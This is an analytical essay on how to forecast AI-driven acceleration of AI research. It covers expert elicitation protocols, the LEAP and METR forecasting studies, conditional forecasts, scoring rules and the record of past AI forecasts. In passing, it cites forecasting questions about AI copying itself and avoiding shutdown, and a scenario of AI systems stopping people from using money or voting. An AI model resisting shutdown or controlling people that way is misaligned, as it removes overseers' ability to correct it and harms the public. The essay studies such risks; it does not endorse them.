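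Suppose two experts both give a range of 2 to 6 and a best estimate of 3, but one is 60% confident in the range and the other is 90% confident. To compare them, analysts can convert both ranges to the same confidence level, such as 80%. A simple way to do this is to multiply the distance from the best estimate to each end of the range by the ratio of the new confidence level to the old one. The first expert's ratio is 80/60, which widens the range to 1.7 to 7. The second expert's is 80/90, which narrows it to 2.1 to 5.7.

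Next, a facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names and asks why they differ. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* describes such a workshop on the spread of an oyster parasite. The organisers split 18 experts into two groups because discussion is thought to work best with fewer than ten people. They also kept two specialists off the panel because those two had helped to write and answer its test questions.

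After the discussion, each member makes a second estimate in private, and the organisers combine these estimates with a formula, so members do not have to agree. Some formulas give more weight to members who did well on test questions.

In Delphi, the older method from which IDEA developed, experts answer a questionnaire without meeting, receive an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. This suits people who live far apart or who would defer to a famous colleague, but it takes time, and experts drop out between rounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a faster version that uses generative AI to help the group reach a consensus. The same model could nudge every panel that uses it in the same direction, a new problem that organisers would have to watch for on questions about AI's own future.

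*Had enough of experts?* (2024) describes the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which experts first take a short course in probability. They can then express their views by the "roulette" method, placing chips in columns that stand for ranges of values. An expert who places 4 of 20 chips on "more than ten times faster" gives that outcome a 20% probability. After a facilitated discussion, the group agrees on one distribution. This distribution should represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to everyone, so no expert has to give up a personal opinion.

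An agreed distribution is useful to an engineer or a doctor who needs a single input for a calculation. It is less useful when experts are split into two camps. If half a panel gives an intelligence explosion a 2% probability and the other half gives it 60%, an agreed figure of 25% matches nobody's view and hides the disagreement that a planner most needs to know about. With IDEA and Delphi, organisers can publish the individual answers as well as the combined one.

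### Whether the steps improve the answers

Some steps have better evidence behind them than others. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites earlier studies to support asking for ranges to reduce overconfidence. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites research in which sharing information made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate, and early studies in which IDEA performed well against prediction markets.

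The support for private revision and written reasons comes more from practical experience. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of clinical trials, warns that experts can differ widely because some have misread the question, the evidence or the task. Written reasons can reveal a misreading that would not be visible from the estimate alone, and a second estimate lets the expert correct it.

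Some evidence also supports the protocol as a whole. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that IDEA groups accurately predicted which research findings other scientists could replicate. The people reporting this helped develop IDEA, so they too have an interest in it. Replication is also easier to forecast, because many replications have already been attempted and the results arrive fairly soon. No experiment has shown that any protocol improves forecasts of unprecedented events.

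The main objection to discussion is that it may produce conformity instead of accuracy. People move towards the majority to avoid standing out, or because a colleague argues well, and the narrower spread of answers then looks like greater knowledge. Anonymous answers and private second estimates reduce the social pressure, but an expert may still privately decide that the majority is probably right. Organisers can look for this by publishing the estimates from before and after the discussion and asking people who changed theirs to explain why. Learning of a relevant experiment is a better reason to change an estimate than seeing the median.

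Experts' judgements may be correlated even if the experts never meet. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) reports strong correlations between experts' judgements and points out that formal protocols give everyone the same evidence, which makes independence doubtful. If *n* experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than two. Organisers therefore gain more from adding people who have different information than from adding people who have read the same papers.

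### LEAP's panel and procedure

LEAP has applied several of these ideas on a large scale since June 2025. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts, made up of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions.

The organisers began with lists that anyone could reconstruct, such as the most-cited AI researchers, the lead contributors to large models and the staff of think tanks that work on AI. They also asked each person to recommend two people likely to agree with them and two likely to disagree. Unlike Field and colleagues, they did not look for people who had written about recursive self-improvement, so the panel includes many who had no particular reason to think about it.

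Self-selection affected LEAP nonetheless. Of the 881 policy specialists on the organisers' lists, 96 (11%) took part, compared with 57 (3.5%) of the 1,640 people from industry. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has done much to promote concern about AI risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered, under a broad definition that counted anyone working on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to the movement, helped to fund the panel.

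The Institute corrects for this by giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups, and found that doing so hardly changed its main results. Weighting makes the laboratory staff who answered count for about twice as much, but it can't supply the views of those who declined, who may be the people closest to the newest systems.

Each monthly survey has five or six questions, with background information, past figures and resolution criteria. For quantities, panellists usually forecast a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. They also explain their reasoning in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and received about $167. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes and received half as much. Panellists can also win prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations.

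Even helpful background information can anchor experts' forecasts. Before panellists forecast what share of Americans' working hours would be assisted by generative AI, they saw a figure of 2%, taken from an early version of a study whose later version implied about 4%. The median expert forecast for 2030 was 18%, and nobody can tell what it would have been if the experts had seen the newer figure.

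Some panellists skip questions on which they have inside information. This protects company secrets and is fair to the other panellists, who are competing for prizes, but it leaves some questions without forecasts from the people who know most about them. An organiser who wants that knowledge would need another arrangement, such as confidential interviews without prizes.

The procedure Murphy and colleagues describe has no discussion between first and second estimates. Panellists can compare their answers with others' once the results are published by the Institute, which plans to repeat some questions every year. LEAP is therefore closer to a well-paid, carefully scored survey than to Delphi or IDEA. It avoids most of the pressure to conform, but experts have less chance to discover that they have misunderstood a question. The organisers had to discard a question on AI in schools because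 panellists had read it in opposite ways.

In its first three surveys, LEAP found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, unlike the divide that Field and colleagues describe. Both findings may be right, because few of LEAP's industry panellists work at the very top companies, and most of its early questions were about the spread and effects of AI, not whether AI research would accelerate itself.

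LEAP's fourth survey, in late 2025, focused on AI research and development, but largely through indirect measures such as hiring, data centres and company valuations. The median expert expected the leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from about $14 million. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some panellists attributed high valuations to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in more revenue without more staff. Only the second explanation involves automation, and readers of the survey could not have told the two apart without the panellists' written reasons.

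## Forecasts that depend on a test result

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming another has happened, such as the probability of a rapid acceleration if AI passes a certain test. At CSET's workshop, both camps could explain the same evidence after it appeared. Conditional questions make this harder because forecasters have to state in advance how much a result would change their minds.

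The answers also show which tests are worth building. If forecasters would barely change their forecasts whether AI passed or failed, the test will not resolve their disagreement, even if it measures coding skill accurately.

### What METR asked

METR ran its 2025 pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, using eight experts and ten superforecasters. It chose experts with experience in technical AI research or in forecasting AI progress. Only one had a doctorate in computer science, and METR does not consider the group representative of AI specialists.

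The main question was about effective compute. Its growth between an old model and a better new one is the factor by which the old model's developers would have to increase their computing power to match the new model. This assumes that they keep the algorithms of their own day and have about three months to adapt to the extra computing power. If the new model used twice as much computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Ajeya Cotra used the measure in a 2020 forecast of AGI, and later forecasting models used it to estimate how far AI must improve between automating 20% of research tasks and automating all of them.

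Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This would be a threefold acceleration because the same growth would take a third of the time. If, for example, effective compute grew tenfold a year over those six years, or a millionfold in total, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to match that in two.

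Both groups thought that growth in physical computing power was unlikely to speed up much, so most of any acceleration would have to come from better software. For example, suppose the tenfold yearly growth came from a factor of 4 from more chips and a factor of 2.5 from better algorithms. If chips kept growing at the same pace, thousandfold yearly growth would require a factor of 250 from algorithms, or about six years of algorithmic progress in one. Participants thought post-training was the part of AI development most likely to accelerate.

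"The same performance" is hard to define for models of very different ability. Earlier research often measured how accurately a model predicts text, but this misses improvements from post-training. METR instead told participants to imagine a panel of experts comparing the models' economic value. Somebody would have to convene a real panel before anyone could score the forecasts.

A low answer may also reflect doubt about the timing, even from someone who expects automated research to speed up progress eventually. The last two-year period that fits the question starts in January 2027, and the conditions were about what AI would achieve by 2027, so the acceleration would have to begin at almost the same time as the achievement.

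### Which results would change minds

Participants also estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects. This assumption raised the experts' median only from 20% to 20.5%, but raised the superforecasters' from 8% to 18%.

High scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would have given either group little reason to change its forecasts, because many participants already expected AI to exceed human performance on it by 2027. One participant also pointed out that the tasks were shorter and easier than the month-long projects and might not capture novelty or open-ended planning.

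A third condition was that a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Under that condition, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. A panel's verdict is less useful as a warning than a test result, because the acceleration may already have begun by the time the panel agrees.

Month-long projects are the most promising of the three, because their results could change the superforecasters' forecasts and someone could build the test. The test would be expensive. For comparison, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot from November 2026, gave each participant eight hours of active working time.

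### Checking that the answers fit together

A person's conditional and unconditional forecasts constrain each other. Let A be the threefold acceleration and C the condition that AI beats human researchers on month-long projects. By the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(C) × P(A if C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(A if not C)

Suppose a superforecaster gave the group's median answers, 8% for acceleration overall and 18% if C happens, and thought C had a 30% chance. The cases in which AI succeeds contribute 0.30 × 18, or 5.4 percentage points, to the 8%. The other 2.6 points must come from the 70% of cases in which it does not, so the probability of acceleration in those cases is 2.6 / 0.70, or about 4%. After the test, this person's forecast would be either 18% or about 4%.

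The 30% is only an illustration, because METR's summary does not give the participants' probabilities for C. But by the law of total probability, anyone who answered 8% and 18% must put C at no more than about 44%, since otherwise the cases where C occurs would alone contribute more than 8 points.

An expert might put the probability of acceleration at 20% overall and at 20.5% if AI succeeds on the test. If this expert gives AI a 30% chance of succeeding, their forecast would fall only to 19.8% if it failed, so they consider the test almost irrelevant. Another expert could give the same two forecasts but be 95% sure that AI will succeed. For this expert, failure would cut the probability of acceleration to 10.5%, so the test would be well worth running. Telling the two experts apart requires knowing how likely each thought AI was to succeed.

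Organisers easily forget to ask for that number. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) left it out of the interviews on AI risk reported in *Conditional Trees*, and later regretted it. They asked for it in their follow-up survey, which also checked each answer automatically and prompted respondents to revise their figures if P(C) × P(A if C) exceeded their overall probability of A.

METR concluded that seeing whether AI could compete with people on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. That is true only if AI succeeds, which both groups gave a 30% chance. If it did, the gap between their medians would shrink from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their forecasts. If it failed, the gap would grow to about 16 points. The average of the two gaps, weighted by their probabilities, is about 12 points, the same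 as before the test.

If two people agree on how likely each test result is, and both would revise their forecasts as the law of total probability requires, the expected gap between their forecasts after the test is at least as large as the gap before it. A test can therefore be expected to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely its results are.

### Why group medians can break the rule

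Each person's forecasts should obey the law of total probability, but a group's medians need not. Suppose three people all think that AI has a 50% chance of passing a test, and give these probabilities of acceleration:

| | If AI passes | If AI fails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Second person | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Third person | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Median | 20% | 10% | 20% |

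Each person's forecasts are consistent, since the overall figure is the average of the other two. The medians, however, violate the law of total probability, which would require an overall figure of 15%. They also make it look as if a pass would change nothing, although it would double the first person's probability. The experts' median in the pilot might have stayed near 20% for the same reason.

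Averages would satisfy the law in this example, but they can violate it when people disagree about the condition. McCaslin and colleagues asked eight superforecasters about a scenario in which, by 2030, AI systems prevent large numbers of people from using their money, voting or moving freely. On average, they gave the scenario a 16% chance and thought it would make human extinction from AI 13 times as likely. No single person could consistently hold both views. Since 0.16 × 13 is about 2, the scenario alone would contribute about twice the total risk.

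One superforecaster caused the discrepancy. This person gave the scenario only a 0.5% chance but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The other seven thought the scenario much more likely but would hardly have changed their forecasts, and all eight sets of forecasts could be internally consistent.

The 4% calculated above is therefore an answer for one imaginary superforecaster, not for the group. Organisers can publish each participant's answers under an alias so that readers can check them, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its *adversarial-collab* data set for a related project on AI risk.

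### Measuring what a question is worth

McCaslin and colleagues looked for better conditions by asking 21 experts and three superforecasters, in interviews, which events before 2100 would most change their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions and scored a selection by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty.

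If p is the overall probability, q the probability of the condition, and p₁ and p₀ the probabilities with and without it, then:

Value of information = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

Here H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x) is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Dividing the result by H(p) gives the share of the present uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove.

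For the imaginary superforecaster who answered 8%, 18% and 30%, the month-long test would remove about 9% of the uncertainty about acceleration. For an expert who answered 20%, 20.5% and 30%, it would remove less than 0.01%. The score depends on both how much an event would change the forecast and how likely the event is, so an event that would change the forecast a lot still scores low if it almost certainly won't happen.

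Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to superforecasters as popular questions from forecasting websites. Popular questions about AI capabilities often scored poorly. For example, learning whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040 would reduce the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction by only 0.14%. But the samples were tiny, and no difference between any two individual questions was statistically significant.

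Making conditional forecasts may also change a person's overall forecast. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about 16 scenarios, covering every combination of four possible events. The probabilities had to add up to 100%, and each person could see the overall risk their answers implied. Two of the seven had raised their overall estimates since the first survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. They may have changed their estimates because of the exercise or because of news in the more than six months between surveys.

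### The disagreement that acceleration would not settle

Participants in the pilot also estimated the chances of four extreme events in society at large, involving disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and unprecedented changes in the world's energy use, such as a doubling or halving within a year. For every event, the experts' median was over 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

This gap remained even when forecasters assumed that AI research would speed up threefold or tenfold. Both groups raised their estimates by similar factors, but from very different starting points. Tripling a probability of 20% adds 40 percentage points, while tripling one of 0.3% adds 0.6. The superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent such rapid changes, even if AI research sped up.

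The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a similar disagreement that persisted through eight weeks of discussion. The Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

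Participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and narrow their disagreement. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would change their views. But the Institute expected one of the best questions to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap over existential catastrophe. A test of AI research could therefore help people agree on whether acceleration is coming, even if they still disagree widely about how dangerous it would be.

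Some of the pilot's gap may come from the wording. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, but superforecasters were divided on this, so the two groups may have been answering questions about different scenarios. *All Forecasting Is Conditional Forecasting*, an essay on comparing forecasters' views, argues that people often disagree because they see the world differently, and that a list of conditional questions may not reveal those differences. In this case, organisers could ask how likely AGI is if the acceleration happens, and then ask about disasters with and without AGI.

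### A condition is not a cause

Forecasters may think AI research is much more likely to accelerate if AI passes a test by 2027. A pass by then would be evidence that companies had spent heavily and that AI was improving quickly, either of which could cause the acceleration. The forecast therefore doesn't show that the pass itself would cause the acceleration, or that preventing it would keep research slow.

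*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example from politics. Forecasters might expect a weak economy if the opposition wins an election, because a weak economy would have helped it win. Their forecast would not show that voting for the opposition harms the economy.

A conditional forecast can even point in the opposite direction from the causal effect. The superforecasters in McCaslin and colleagues' study thought extinction from AI was less likely if no well-aligned AGI existed by 2070. The lack of an aligned AGI may have suggested to them that nobody had built AGI of any kind, and they probably did not think alignment was dangerous.

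A company's model could also reach the score a forecast depends on without gaining the research ability that the score is meant to indicate. One participant in METR's pilot expected developers to train their models for RE-Bench to some extent, even if unintentionally, which could improve the models' scores more than their ability to do other research.

One remedy is to hold other factors fixed, for instance by asking about a pass and a failure at the same level of spending. The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, since ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024. AI forecasters could answer that many questions, but Alexander reports that about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is studying the problem in Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Unlike in the real world, researchers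 can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

### Conditions that never come true

If AI does not beat researchers on month-long projects by 2027, nobody can score the forecasts that assumed it would. Prediction markets refund bets when the condition fails, which is fair to the bettors but provides no evidence about who was right.

Even when a condition is met, people see only one of the two possible outcomes. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for large sets of questions. Language models proposed a smaller question related to each of 293 prediction-market questions, and the study compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before and after the smaller question was settled. A single price change cannot show how informative the smaller question was, because nobody knows how the price would have moved after the opposite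 answer. But averaging the changes over many questions gives an unbiased estimate of the average value of information.

The best models only narrowly outperformed a baseline that used random timing, so finding informative questions is still hard for AI. The method also needs many comparable cases with active markets, but AI research will be automated for the first time only once, if at all.

Forecasts of the long-term outcome may also take decades to score. Metaculus's *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public forecasting series based on McCaslin and colleagues' work, pairs the question of extinction with each of four earlier indicators and stays open until 2100.

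Organisers can at least score people's forecasts of the test result itself, before they know whether the forecasts that depend on it were right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports how forecasters did on a trial in which novices, some with help from language models, attempted three laboratory tasks. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI help to complete all three, but only 5.2% did. Forecasters can therefore be badly wrong about the result that their other forecasts depend on.

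## Calibration and the record so far

A forecaster who misses badly may have had poor judgement or bad luck. Telling the two apart takes a scoring rule and many questions whose answers are known. Several dozen forecasts about AI and other technologies have now resolved, enough to start checking how good the forecasters are, though none of these forecasts was about recursive self-improvement itself.

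### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 20% chance each, about one in five of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla forecast the same 20 yes-or-no questions, and six of the events happen. Ana says 30% every time, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate between events that happen and events that don't. Ben says 50% for ten questions, five of which come true, and 10% for the other ten, one of which does. Ben is well calibrated and also discriminates. Carla's forecasts match Ben's, except that Carla says 90% where Ben says 50%, so Carla discriminates equally well but is overconfident.

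The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is the average of −ln(x), where x is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better on both scores.

| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Ben | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Carla | 0.25 | 0.76 |
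| Saying 50% every time | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Carla's overconfidence cancels out everything gained by sorting the questions well.

Both rules are "proper", meaning that people get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If someone believes the probability is q but states p, their expected Brier penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q.

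The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on events that forecasters thought very unlikely. If an event happens after one person gave it 2% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier penalties are almost the same, at 0.96 and 0.998, but their logarithmic penalties are 3.9 and 6.9. A forecast of 0% would receive an infinite logarithmic penalty. An organiser who cares about the difference between 2% and 0.1% therefore needs the logarithmic score.

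### Why one event cannot test a forecaster

In METR's pilot, experts gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. If the acceleration happens, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 2.5 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favour the superforecasters' forecast by only 1.15 to 1 (0.92 to 0.80). Either result would be too little evidence to show which group forecasts better.

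Even a fairly large difference between two probability estimates takes many questions to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to every question, and a critic thinks the true figure is 20%. With ten questions, the forecaster expects one event and the critic expects two, and luck could easily account for either result. With fifty questions, the forecaster expects five and the critic expects ten. A judge could side with the forecaster if seven or fewer events happen, and with the critic if eight or more do. This rule gives the right verdict 88% of the time if the true figure is 10%, and 81% of the time if it is 20%. Separating 1% from 2% about as reliably would take roughly 600 questions.

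These numbers hold only if the questions are independent, but a year of rapid progress in language models can settle a dozen questions about AI in the same direction. If the outcomes had a correlation of only 0.1, fifty questions would provide about as much evidence of a forecaster's calibration as eight independent ones.

### The 2022 tournament

The longest record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they deliberated in four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

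Both groups underestimated AI. The Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities they had assigned to four outcomes that occurred:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
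| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes all resulted from the same general improvement in language models, so they are not independent. If they were, together they would favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. The actual ratio is probably much closer to the factor of two to four that each outcome gives alone.

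The experts lost this advantage on climate technology, where both groups expected faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had predicted faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

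Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited both rules. Anyone who reports a panel's accuracy on AI should therefore compare it with the accuracy of a straight line through past data.

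The Institute also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run risk to trust. But the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the tournament doesn't support the long-run views of either the worried or the unworried. With only 38 questions, though, luck accounts for part of the difference between any two people's scores, and this could hide a weak relationship.

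More of the questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### LEAP's overtaken forecasts

LEAP's questions are newer, but AI overtook one of its forecasts within weeks and nearly reached another before the survey closed. The median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), the test of difficult programming problems. GPT-5.2 soon scored 33%, and the Forecasting Research Institute says the question will resolve at that score or higher.

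The percentages make this miss look more precise than it is. A reader commented below the Institute's post that 33% was five problems out of 15. The median forecast was equivalent to about two problems, so the model solved about three more than expected. At the time of the survey, the top four models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. The experts' forecast was too low, but a single set of 15 problems cannot show how much they underestimated AI's programming ability.

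LEAP's other early miss was about the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which METR measures as a time horizon. METR plots each model's success on software tasks against the time a human expert needs for them, fits a curve, and reads off the task length at which the model should succeed 50% or 80% of the time. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked for the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

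On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was already close to the median forecasts of both experts and superforecasters, with more than seven months of the year left. The median expert had not expected an eight-hour horizon until 2030.

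It is hard to tell how far AI has since exceeded these forecasts. A notice added on the same day to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the task set contains too few long tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that abilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated that the best model on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, almost eight times the experts' median forecast for the end of the year. But Naam inferred this figure from scores on other benchmarks, and METR did not measure it.

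Forecasters who work closely with the data have had the same trouble. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a mid-January forecast that the best 50% horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, so Cotra had already allowed for some acceleration. By early March, METR had estimated a newer model's horizon at about 12 hours. On that estimate, more than half of the growth Cotra forecast for the year, measured in doublings, had occurred in less than two months. However, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so there could have been almost no progress or far more than Cotra had predicted for the whole year.

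Reanalyses of METR's data suggest that organisers would do better to ask forecasters how fast time horizons will double than whether a model will reach a particular number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative method. The horizons themselves were much less stable. A consistent error in the human completion times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

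Equal multiples of the time horizon may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, choosing the method by how well its predictions did under proper scoring rules. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extrapolated the early growth to longer tasks would have been relying on some unusually easy gains.

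### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey had more participants and clearer results. Its 421 participants came mostly through social media and AI Digest's newsletter, and were far from typical. According to Epoch AI, half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, like human extinction. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less.

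| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
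| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. These forecasts were much more accurate than the tournament's, but they covered one year instead of three. About two-thirds of participants also had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

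The close match on RE-Bench is also uncertain, because the 1.13 comes from a run of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the original seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks that two other leading models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. In that case, the forecast would have been too low.

On Cybench, a test of hacking ability, some respondents ignored the existing trend because the tasks looked hard. Many others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since these would invite scrutiny. They were therefore partly forecasting what companies would disclose, a problem that also affects any question whose answer depends on a company's internal figures.

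The biggest miss was on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date because part of it came from August 2024. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents had assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold. As Epoch AI observes, these respondents were probably more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else, and they still expected little more than half the actual revenue.

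The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. This is very weak evidence of poor judgement, because there were only three questions and one company decided them all. A fourth question, on persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

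### From benchmarks to self-improvement

Only benchmark forecasts have much of a track record, so planners would like to know whether people who forecast benchmarks well can also be trusted to forecast recursive self-improvement.

An AI that automates research will need the coding and machine-learning skills that several of these tests measure, so a person who keeps underestimating those skills will probably expect automation too late. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best AI forecasters succeeded by taking steady trends seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. It correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents, and it was roughly right about how much computing power the largest training run of 2024 would use.

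In the AI Digest survey, however, respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well on its questions as those who expected it later. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that, since the median respondent expected it in 2030 and was about right on benchmarks, the world would "naively" seem to be on track for that date. But the results support later dates equally well. Someone who believes benchmarks leave out most of what researchers do can expect rapid gains on them and still think AI is decades from replacing researchers.

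Benchmarks leave out a lot of real AI research. Epoch AI describes RE-Bench tasks as "clean", with quick feedback and little happening at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Naam compared benchmark-based estimates of AI time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google about their own staff's use of AI. For the same models at 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Critics have replied that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead. The gap is large enough that a fair amount of correction for these objections would not close it, though a full correction might.

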